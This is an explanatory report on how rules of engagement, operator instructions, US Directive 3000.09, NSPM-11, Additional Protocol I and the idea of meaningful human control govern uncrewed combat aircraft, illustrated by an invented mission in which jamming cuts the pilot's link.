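# How far rules of engagement and operator instructions control uncrewed combat aircraft

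## Uncrewed combat aircraft, rules of engagement and operator instructions

An uncrewed combat aircraft is an armed aircraft with no one aboard. A person may fly it remotely, its software may fly it, or they may share control. Air forces have used the remotely controlled kind for more than twenty years. The newer kind flies largely by itself, and the armed forces buying it say a human will still decide when it uses force.

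Two sets of orders are meant to ensure that a human decides when and how an uncrewed combat aircraft uses force. Political and military authorities issue rules of engagement (ROE), which set out when, where, how and against whom force may be used. The person in charge of a particular aircraft gives operator instructions before or during its flight. The phrase "a human decides" leaves out the details that determine whether these orders still control the aircraft once an enemy is jamming its radio link.

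### Types of aircraft, and two kinds of autonomy

A remotely piloted aircraft, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, has a crew in a ground station who steer it over a satellite link, watch its camera feed and fire its missiles. If the link fails, the aircraft can fly home but cannot fight.

A loitering munition is part aircraft and part missile. It circles over an area until its operator or its software finds a target, then dives and destroys itself. It has no separate weapon to hold back, so a human who wants to stop the attack must do so before the dive or, on models that allow it, during it.

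A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is a jet-powered uncrewed aircraft built to fly with crewed fighters and take tasks from a human operator. *The Missing Pieces of NATO's Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* (Anderson, 2025) describes a range of such aircraft, from a "loyal wingman" that works closely with one fighter to a platform that receives only occasional updates from a human. The US Air Force has two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that both have fired missiles in tests and are in production, and that the service wants at least 500 CCAs by 2032. CCAs are the hardest case for human control because they carry long-range missiles into the most dangerous airspace and need the least steering from an operator.

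Autonomy in flight is separate from autonomy over force. The Phalanx gun on many warships doesn't fly, but it can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without further human action. A CCA can take off, hold formation, pick a route and land by itself and still have no authority to fire. According to DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’*, US officials in 2022 envisioned software flying the aircraft and a person consenting before it released any weapon. US policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, draws a similar distinction. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that engages only targets or target groups that a human selected, and an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action.

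An uncrewed combat aircraft with no permission to fire can still give an opponent grounds to fire first, through its manoeuvres or use of sensors. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) is an unclassified guide that four serving and retired officers drafted because real rules of engagement are generally secret. It lists behaviour that may signal an imminent attack, including adopting an attack profile, closing within weapon range and illuminating another aircraft with radar. Mission autonomy software, which turns an operator's task into routes, manoeuvres, sensor use and weapon preparation, may make an aircraft do all of these in ordinary flying.

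### Rules, law and instructions

National governments authorise ROE, or the governing body of an organisation such as the United Nations does so with their agreement. In the United States the Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues them. Lower-level commanders add rules for their own missions, and these rules must comply with those set by higher levels.

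Cole and colleagues' model rules are a menu of prohibitions, restrictions and permissions, with blanks for the area, the enemy force or the type of weapon. If no rule covers an action, the commander may take it only in self-defence. A senior commander can also retain a rule, which then has no effect until that commander activates it for a single case, a period or an area. Commanders may tighten the rules they receive but not loosen them.

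The law of armed conflict binds forces whatever their orders say. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to take constant care to spare civilians, and it forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. ROE must comply with that law and are often stricter. For example, a government may ban every attack with foreseeable civilian damage, even where the law would allow some, so a lawful strike can still breach the ROE.

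The operator, not the ROE, assigns missions and gives tactical instructions, such as an order to patrol a certain area or attack a certain aircraft. Broader instructions leave more decisions to the software. In an American test in February 2026, the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed an uncrewed MQ-20 Avenger to manoeuvre, change waypoints, fly patrol patterns and carry out simulated engagements (The Aviationist, *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test*, 2026). In another American test in October, an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A "high-level directives" (Stassis, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, 2026).

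A CCA receives only the part of the ROE that somebody has turned into settings. Soldiers also seldom see the full text and work from a pocket card. Anderson points out that NATO's rules already contain elements that convert well into numbers: geographic safe zones, lists of sensitive targets, safe-distance charts and estimates of collateral damage. The rest depends on the operator's judgement.

### Grounds for opening fire

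ROE can permit fire because of a target's status or its conduct. Once a government has declared an enemy's forces hostile, a target's identity can be enough. Conduct is the basis of self-defence, which responds to a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against a nation, its forces or others under their protection. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent use of force. Cole and colleagues say that it requires both capability and intention, and a reasonable belief based on all the facts known at the time. They add that no checklist of signs can settle whether it exists. For example, a fighter that flies towards a patrol with its radar on may be attacking or testing how the patrol reacts.

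American unit commanders always keep the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. This is hard to apply to an aircraft with no one aboard. The Sanremo model has separate rules for defending people and for protecting a force's property, so anyone drafting rules for collaborative combat aircraft must decide whether one under attack may shoot back, and who makes that decision.

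Positive identification is the degree of certainty about a target's identity that the rules require before anyone uses force. The rules can also specify how to reach that certainty. Under the Sanremo model, they may require visual identification, or some number or combination of other means: thermal imaging, intercepted signals, data from other units, the track's origin and behaviour, or identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, since a friendly aircraft with a faulty IFF set doesn't reply either. These requirements matter most beyond visual range, where no pilot can see the target by eye. The Sanremo model has a separate rule to permit or forbid air-to-air attacks at that distance.

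Air defence units also work under one of three control states, within whatever the ROE allow:

- Under "weapons free", they may fire at any aircraft that they have not positively identified as friendly.
- Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at aircraft that they have positively identified as hostile.
- Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

A commander can change the weapons control state with a short message. "Weapons free" permits attacks on any aircraft not identified as friendly, including unknown ones, while "weapons tight" permits attacks only on aircraft identified as hostile.

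### Who is in the loop, and for what

People debating autonomous weapons usually classify them by the human's place in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for approval. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a human watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without human approval or supervision. In practice, the first two differ when the operator says nothing or the radio link is dead, because the first then holds its fire while the second shoots.

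Officials do not keep to these meanings. Major General R. Scott Jobe of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command told reporters in 2022 that there would be "a human on the loop for the foreseeable future", then spoke of a human "in or on the loop" who would pick a track and have the aircraft engage it, according to DefenseScoop. Anderson likewise uses "human on the loop" for a person who authorises every attack, but both descriptions are of a human in the loop.

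A more serious problem is that people apply the labels to whole aircraft, though a label means little unless it refers to a specific function. A single CCA can have the human out of the loop for formation flying, on the loop for its route and radar, and in the loop for missile release. Jobe thought an airman might also have to approve some "non-kinetic" tools, which include electronic and cyber attack.

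It is more useful to ask at what moment a human acts. There are three such points.

Prior limits are those that people set before or at the start of a mission, such as limits on area, duration, target type and number of weapons. They need no radio link, but someone has to write them without knowing what the aircraft will encounter.

Release permission is a human's approval to fire at a particular target or group of targets. It is more recent and more specific than rules of engagement, but only as reliable as the information the human has. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior US Air Force acquisition officer, on a "massive cognitive load" that already overwhelms operators. Cropsey wants to make a very complex battle simple for the person who makes the lethal decisions. That would help, but it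 would also mean that software selects what the person sees.

Intervention means that a human stops, redirects or overrules the aircraft while it is operating. It requires a working link, a person who is paying attention, and enough time to act.

### An invented mission

Suppose a government has joined an ally's defence against a hostile air force, and one crewed fighter and two CCAs are patrolling over a strait. The last steps in this example follow the pattern of the YFQ-44A's missile test in July 2026. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) reported that software received a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired.

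1. The cabinet decides to defend the ally's airspace and to keep the war out of a neutral country to the north. Ministers decide.
2. Officials and military lawyers draft the ROE, and ministers approve them. Pilots may attack the enemy's combat aircraft over the strait, must identify each one by two separate means, and may not enter neutral airspace. The air commander retains the rule on fire beyond visual range.
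3. The air commander activates that rule from 14:00 to 18:00 and orders "weapons tight". The commander decides.
4. Planners load each CCA with a patrol box, a time window, a permitted target type, a limit of two missiles and a route home in case the link fails. The planners decide, within what the software is able to represent. The US *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) tells military lawyers and operators to "speak the same language"; at this step software engineers have to speak it too.
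5. The fighter pilot orders one CCA to patrol the northern half of the box. The pilot decides on the task. The software decides on height, speed, heading and when to switch on the radar.
6. At 15:10:00 the CCA's radar picks up an aircraft. The software merges the signal with data from a ground station into a single track and labels it an enemy fighter, because it came from an enemy base and its radar emissions match. The software decides, using thresholds that engineers chose months earlier.
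7. At 15:10:20 the pilot looks at the symbol and the two means of identification beside it, and approves an attack. The pilot decides.
8. The CCA turns, accelerates, computes when the missile has the best chance of a hit, and fires at 15:11:05. The software decides on the moment and the position. Near the end of its flight the missile steers by its own radar.

The pilot approved an attack on the aircraft represented by a symbol, based on the situation at 15:10:20. The launch came 45 seconds later, long enough for an aircraft flying at 900 kilometres an hour to cover about 11 kilometres. The target may have turned towards the neutral border in that time. Another aircraft may also have crossed its path, and the software may have attached the track to the wrong aircraft.

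Suppose the enemy jams the link at 15:10:30. If the designers made the pilot's approval valid until the pilot withdraws it, the CCA fires. If they made it lapse when the link is lost, the CCA holds its fire. Both designs are consistent with the statement that a human must approve every release. Cole and colleagues end their model targeting checklist with a duty to keep monitoring a permitted attack and to reassess it if circumstances change. The pilot cannot act on that duty during the last 35 seconds before launch. Only the software can check anything in that time, and only against conditions that people built into it beforehand.

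The same gap appears in the US Air Force's July 2026 release *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, which states that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator keeps command and control "at all times". In the next paragraph, General Dale White says the tests show that a CCA can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the human decision is step 7 and the sequence is step 8. The extent of the operator's control then depends on how wide the parameters are and how long they stay valid, and the release gives neither. The promise of control "at all times" is harder to defend, since an enemy may be able to cut the link.

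### Contested airspace

Airspace is contested when an enemy can shoot, jam radio links, disrupt satellite navigation or deceive sensors. These threats weaken different points of control. Jamming prevents the operator from intervening or giving release permission for a new target. That leaves only the aircraft's prior limits and its lost-link behaviour, which is what its makers programmed it to do when it cannot reach its operator. Loss of satellite navigation weakens the prior limits, because an aircraft must be able to determine its position to stay within a boundary on a map. Deception can undermine release permission even when the link works, because the pilot may approve in good faith an attack on something other than what the display shows. Enemy fire shortens the time for every decision and gives commanders a reason to leave more decisions to software. Air forces are buying CCAs for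 contested airspace, so an arrangement that works only over a clear link covers only the easier part of the job.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how far rules of engagement and operator instructions control uncrewed combat aircraft. Official texts show what governments require, but not whether anyone complies. Arguments about meaningful human control, the disputed standard for how much and what kind of control is enough, provide a benchmark. Engineering analysis can establish which rules a program can represent and check. Simulations and flight trials show what aircraft do in conditions that testers chose, and experiments on supervisors measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes. Accident investigations reconstruct how trained crews and automated air defences shot down friendly aircraft. Recent wars show how drones perform under real jamming, but the accounts come mostly from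 governments and manufacturers with a stake in what is reported.

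## What the written rules require

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the most detailed public text on armed uncrewed aircraft. It governs the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. President Donald Trump has ordered a rewrite, so the first question is whether the 2023 text is still in force.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

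On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest public version.

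An unpublished revision is possible. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the secretary must notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but this notice does not go to the public. NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex, according to a summary of its orders in Small Wars Journal (2026).

Public accounts give only a rough idea of what the new directive should contain. According to the Small Wars Journal summary, the directive must ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. NSPM-11 also aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Nobody outside government yet knows whether the department counts the directive's reviews among those barriers.

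### Who selects the target

The directive classifies a weapon by who selects its targets, regardless of how sophisticated its software is. In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, choose when to fire and guide the missile, but an operator must have selected the individual target or "specific target group". A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific target group, but a model of aircraft does not.

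Most of the American position on CCAs depends on that distinction. In the invented mission over the strait, the pilot approved an attack on one track, which makes the CCA semi-autonomous even though its software chose when and where to fire. If planners had instead told it to attack any aircraft of the permitted type inside the patrol box, it would have been an autonomous weapon. The table shows how the directive's definitions apply to five tasks that an air force might design a CCA to do.

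| Intended task | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Attack one track that the pilot selected | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| Attack a particular flight of four fighters that the pilot selected | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| Attack any fighter of a given model inside the patrol box | Autonomous | Required |
| Shoot down missiles in a sudden or massed attack on the crewed fighter, with an operator able to stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Not required |
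| Shoot down missiles heading for the CCA itself, with an operator able to stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Not required |

The semi-autonomous category is looser than it sounds. It covers weapons that are "intended" to engage only selected targets, so a missile that hits the wrong aircraft still counts as semi-autonomous. It also includes missiles that lock on after launch, if crews use tactics that maximise the chance that the seeker finds only the selected target.

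The definition also sets no standard for what the operator must know when selecting a target. If software merges the sensor data, labels a track hostile and puts it at the top of the list, a pilot who picks that track has still selected the target under the definition. The directive separately requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on the system's status, but an interface that meets this requirement can still show a wrong label. CSIS proposes to treat the software that merges sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which would subject it to the same reviews as the aircraft.

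### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive mainly requires that a weapon's design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not define "appropriate". According to a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the word is "a flexible term", and the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon.

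The Congressional Research Service explains human judgment in this sense as broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not as manual control. A commander who sends an aircraft to a particular area for one hour, with a list of permitted target types, has made such decisions. Limits set in advance can therefore satisfy the directive without anyone giving permission to release a weapon. This is why the directive does not require a human in the loop and has an approval procedure for weapons that choose their own targets.

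Officials sometimes describe the directive differently. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 news report, quotes an unnamed Defense Department official as saying that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not use the word "loop", and no system would fit its autonomous category if the official were right. The official may have been describing current practice, which is easier to change than a written rule.

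The US Air Force's promise about CCAs goes further than the directive but covers only one programme. The service said in July 2026 that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons". If that holds, they count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review. Department guidance must require somebody to document that conclusion, which should happen before formal development and again before fielding. The Air Force made the promise in a press release and could withdraw it without amending the directive, although a CCA that selected its own targets would then normally need the senior review.

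General Dale White's description of a CCA working "within pilot-defined parameters" could fit either a semi-autonomous or an autonomous aircraft. The CCA is semi-autonomous if the parameters specify a track or a particular flight, and autonomous if they specify a type of aircraft and an area. In the second case, the Air Force's promise no longer describes it.

### Limits on time and area, and the loss of a link

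The directive requires testing and training to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame, an area and other constraints consistent with commanders' and operators' intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more input from its operator before continuing.

This duty is the closest the directive comes to a rule for jamming. An aircraft that has lost its link cannot obtain input, so it must stop the attack if it is about to breach its limits. But losing the link does not by itself trigger the duty. Suppose again that the enemy jams the CCA over the strait ten seconds after the pilot approves the attack. The aircraft is still inside its permitted area and time window, and its target is still of the permitted type. The directive seems to allow either reading, that the approval still holds or that it lapsed when the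 link was lost.

The 2012 version was more explicit. It required designers to ensure that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost communications, it would not select and engage targets that an operator had not already selected. The 2023 version omits this direct instruction to engineers, although lost communications is the situation CCAs are most likely to meet. Its definitions still partly cover the case, because they class an aircraft intended to pick new targets after losing its link as an autonomous weapon.

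The directive lists jamming, false signals, decoys and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure. The services must minimise the probability and consequences of failure. The department defines this as reducing attacks on the wrong targets to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. It thus accepts some mistaken attacks in principle, but the directive gives no figure for how many.

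The directive requires those who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to follow the applicable rules of engagement (ROE) and the law of war. It does not require the software itself to contain the ROE. Before fielding an autonomous weapon, senior officials must verify that its interface, doctrine and training allow people to use it in line with the ROE they can reasonably expect.

### The senior review, its exemptions and its waiver

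An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second. Among other things, the reviewers check how the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, how it has been tested against realistic enemy action, and whether engineers can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behaviour.

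The review is also required for weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, for modifications that turn an existing weapon into an autonomous one, and for changes to the algorithms, targets or operating environment that take a weapon outside its earlier approval. These provisions suit CCAs, whose makers can change their behaviour by loading new software. Combatant commanders, who run US operations in each region, must get specific approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that needs the review.

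The directive's exemptions are wide for an aircraft like this. Besides semi-autonomous weapons, it exempts some defensive autonomous weapons as long as an operator supervises them. These may defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, and they may defend crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, including over a network. A CCA could therefore shoot down missiles fired at the fighter it accompanies. The directive also exempts non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which may include some electronic attack.

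Two terms limit the defensive exemptions, and both are hard to apply in the air. The target must be "materiel", meaning equipment. An incoming missile clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a crewed fighter does, and the directive leaves the definition to a separate military dictionary. The weapon must also be "operator-supervised", which the directive defines as designed to let operators intervene before unacceptable damage occurs. A CCA could meet that definition because of its design, even if jamming prevents operators from supervising it in flight.

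In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review at the request of one of the reviewing officials. The directive neither defines urgent need nor limits how long a waiver lasts. The separate duties to test the weapon, examine its legality and design it for human judgment still apply. According to the Congressional Research Service, a law for fiscal 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

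Breaking Defense (2023) reported that, according to advocates and experts, the revision had turned a vague review into a clear procedure without imposing major new limits on autonomous weapons.

### The argument over speed

A week after Trump signed NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to object to a hurried rewrite. He warned that weaker safeguards and reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego 2026). He added that an accident could lead other countries to withdraw the bases and overflight permission that American aircraft depend on, so an adversary would have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into attacking the wrong target.

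Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, whether the department had assessed this kind of manipulation, and whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory. The senator wanted answers by 26 June and had received no reply when NOTUS published its report.

Supporters of faster fielding argue that an aircraft that needs its operator for every attack may be useless in contested airspace, where an enemy can cut the link. Senior officials have told Congress and the public that rivals may force the United States to build weapons that do not need an operator for every attack. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that innovation can make a policy out of date in six months and that any discussion must include what adversaries are doing. The US government also argued in a 2018 paper that automated identification and tracking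 can make attacks more accurate and spare civilians.

Hegseth has also made speed an organisational goal. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to fix an acquisition system that lags behind the technology, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. An internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

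Speed is a weaker reason for a rewrite for CCAs than for autonomous weapons in general. If the Air Force keeps its promise, the senior review does not apply to CCAs, so it cannot delay them. A rewrite could speed them up by cutting tests or legal reviews, as Gallego fears. It could also make it easier to let them fire at targets that no operator selected, which would change human control as well as the timetable.

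Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official tasked with updating the directive in 2022, is less worried about the rewrite. He told NOTUS that the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons, but he would still like Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about using force.

### What Congress has required

American legislation on autonomous weapons has so far dealt mostly with reporting. Besides the notices of changes and waivers, the department must send the defence committees a report every year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

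The defence bill for fiscal 2027 could go further. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed on 10 June. The draft would put the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could not abolish it on its own. Weapons would have to allow supervision, provide a way to intervene or end an attack, include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and record the data and logic behind target selection. The department would also keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

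For an aircraft like the CCA, the records may be the most useful of these. Even if the law requires a mechanism for manual control, jamming can cut the radio link it depends on. A stored record of why the software labelled a track hostile would still be available if the aircraft returned, and investigators could use it to check whether the pilot had good information when approving an attack.

The House committee's version was shorter. Liang reports that it told the Pentagon to update its own directive with many of the same issues in mind and left more to the department's discretion. The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text drawn from the House bill and the Senate committee's draft. That text becomes law only if both chambers pass it and the president signs it. Negotiators may have altered or dropped what either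 committee wrote in June, so the Senate provisions are evidence only of what one committee wanted.

### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also try to limit how a force uses its software. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

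The Defense Department says that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use. On that view, suppliers should not add limits of their own. NSPM-11 turned this position into wider policy. It requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

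US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so supplier terms that allow "any lawful use" cover them. Once suppliers accept those terms, the remaining limits are the law of armed conflict, any laws Congress passes, and a directive that the department can rewrite.

### Rules of engagement in public

The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued the current standing American rules of engagement in 2005, and the *Operational Law Handbook* reprints the unclassified part. The rules allow force in self-defence only when it is necessary and in proportion to the threat. When time and circumstances permit, forces should warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw. Personnel at any level may judge that an attack is imminent, and "imminent" need not mean immediate.

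Delegation to "any level" is broad enough to include the fighter pilot who commands a CCA, but it applies to people in the chain of command. The public rules do not extend it to mission autonomy software, and they do not specify what an uncrewed aircraft may do when nobody can communicate with it.

The American standing rules and Cole and colleagues' Sanremo model also have opposite defaults. Under the American rules, a commander may generally use any lawful weapon or tactic for the mission unless a superior has restricted it or kept the decision. Under the Sanremo model, a commander acting outside self-defence needs a rule that permits the action. A human officer learns which system applies, but for software someone must decide whether each action the rules leave out is allowed. Allies who fly CCAs together could therefore load the same list of rules and get different behaviour.

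Publicly available American ROE cards for the 2003 invasion of Iraq defined positive identification as "a reasonable certainty" that a target is a legitimate military one. The Sanremo model is easier to turn into settings, because it lets a commander require a particular number or combination of means of identification. Neither gives a probability that an engineer could use as a threshold.

The directive's exemptions show that American policy accepts supervised autonomous weapons for defending uncrewed vehicles, at least against equipment. The ROE for an operation must still settle whether a commander may kill people to save an uncrewed aircraft. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and Trump called off a retaliatory strike after hearing an estimate of 150 deaths, which he described as "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". His decision concerned retaliation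 rather than immediate self-defence, but it shows that a head of government may value an uncrewed aircraft very differently from a crewed one.

### Precautions and weapons reviews under Additional Protocol I

Much of the law of armed conflict is in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United Kingdom is a party to it. The United States signed but never ratified it, although American military doctrine also requires feasible precautions to protect civilians.

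Article 57 sets out precautions in attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm, and must not launch an attack if they expect excessive harm. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The article separately requires all reasonable precautions to avoid civilian losses in air and sea operations.

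The duty to cancel is the hardest to reconcile with a jammed link. The article does not specify to whom the mistake must become apparent. If an airliner crosses the missile's path after the link fails, the pilot may never know, and the aircraft's sensors may register a change that its software is not programmed to treat as a reason to stop. On one reading, nobody has breached the duty, because nothing became apparent to a person who could act on it, but this reading would give forces an incentive to build aircraft that detect little.

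A stricter reading starts with the earlier decision to send the aircraft. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it stated that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time. Jamming can make a last check impossible, but commanders usually know beforehand that an enemy may jam them. Sending an aircraft that cannot cancel its own attack is then a choice of method, and Article 57 requires care in that choice. The stricter reading fits the text better because it applies the planners' duties in the cases where later duties cannot be met.

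Article 36, the treaty basis for weapons reviews, applies earlier still. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The US directive separately requires legal reviews when the department acquires or modifies autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A CCA that does not go through the senior review therefore still needs a legal one.

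A legal review examines a weapon under the conditions in which its users intend to use it. It cannot approve each later attack, and it becomes less informative as the software changes. For example, a CCA reviewed with one identification program may fly with another a year later. The article does not require states to publish the result or show other states how reviewers reached it.

### British policy

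The United Kingdom uses the word "control" where the United States prefers "judgment". The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, quotes British policy as calling for "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". The Ministry of Defence's more detailed rules on AI, Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024, use the phrase "appropriate human oversight".

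The British standard of "context-appropriate" human involvement leaves much the same freedom as the American standard of "appropriate" human judgment, although it sounds stricter. In the 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, the Ministry of Defence explained that human involvement could mean real-time supervision or control through the limits that people set for a system's operation. An aircraft with no live link could therefore comply if people set tight limits beforehand. The ministry rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. The American directive has no equivalent ban, though a weapon that allowed no human judgment would fail its central requirement.

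### Secret rules and undisclosed reviews

Governments keep secret the documents that would settle how a particular CCA may fight. In the American standing rules, the guidance on who may declare an enemy force hostile is in a classified appendix. ROE for specific operations are usually classified too, as, presumably, are the settings that planners load into an aircraft. This secrecy has a sound military reason, because an enemy who knew how long an approval lasted after the link failed would know how long to keep jamming. It also prevents outsiders from checking official promises.

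The department's silence about weapon reviews is harder to justify on those grounds. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service found that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review that the 2012 directive created. When asked in January 2023 whether any had done so since, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual systems (Human Rights Watch, 2023). DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports the same refusal later that year. The public texts do not show whether the department has built no weapon that needs a review, categorizes its weapons so as to avoid one, or reviews them in secret.

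The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles and its responsible-AI strategy. But a congressional watchdog reported in October 2026 that Pentagon weapons and other projects that use AI do not always closely follow the department's guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

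## What meaningful human control means, and what states have agreed

American and British policy both let the government using a weapon decide how much human involvement is enough. Since 2013 campaigners, philosophers and diplomats have looked for a standard that outsiders could apply too, and most of them call it meaningful human control. People in this debate disagree about what a person must know and decide, and how long before the weapon fires, but hardly any of them defends a weapon that nobody controls.

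### Where the phrase comes from

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on British policy. Ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control. The group asked what kind of control they meant, and called for meaningful control over each attack.

The first premise of its case was that almost nobody accepts a machine that applies force with no human control. The second was that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not really control the attack. Later in 2013 the group listed what a person needs to control an attack: information about the target area and about why the system suggested the target, a deliberate act to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome.

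Article 36's focus on individual attacks makes its standard stricter than the American one. If a commander orders a CCA to attack any enemy fighter in a patrol box for four hours, the commander has chosen the type of target, the area and the duration, but nobody has considered any particular attack. Directive 3000.09 would allow that order after a senior review, but Article 36's standard would not.

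### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase its most precise definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from a theory of moral responsibility in which people control their actions when the process behind those actions responds to reasons and is one they have accepted as their own. They extended this theory to machines that act on people's behalf, and arrived at two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

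They call one condition tracking. The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. One way to test this is to ask whether the system would have held fire if different facts had given those people a reason to do so.

The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

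Neither condition requires anyone to steer or watch the aircraft, so an aircraft out of radio contact can in principle meet both. An operator with a live video feed can still fail the tracing condition if they do not understand the system.

### A permission given ten minutes earlier

Suppose the pilot in the invented mission over the strait approves an attack on one enemy fighter at 15:10. The fighter turns away and the enemy jams the link. The CCA follows the fighter and fires at 15:20, because its designers made approvals last until the pilot withdraws them. An aircraft flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 150 kilometres in those ten minutes.

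Whether this attack meets the tracking condition depends on what the software checks before launch. The pilot approved the attack because two separate means had identified the fighter as hostile, and because it was over the strait during the permitted hours. Software can check whether the fighter is still over the strait, whether the permitted hours have ended, and whether the fighter's radar emissions still match the identification. If the CCA would hold its fire after any of these changed, it responds to those reasons. But with the link jammed, the aircraft could not be told if the two governments had agreed a ceasefire at 15:15, or if the enemy pilot had radioed an offer to defect.

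The relevant reasons also belong to different people. In 2020, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed ranking these reasons by how close they are to the action. The pilot's plan to shoot down this fighter is close, while the ministers' aim of keeping the war out of the neutral country is more distant. A CCA that chases its target across the border responds to the pilot's plan but not to the ministers' aim. ROE exist so that the ministers' aim prevails in such a case.

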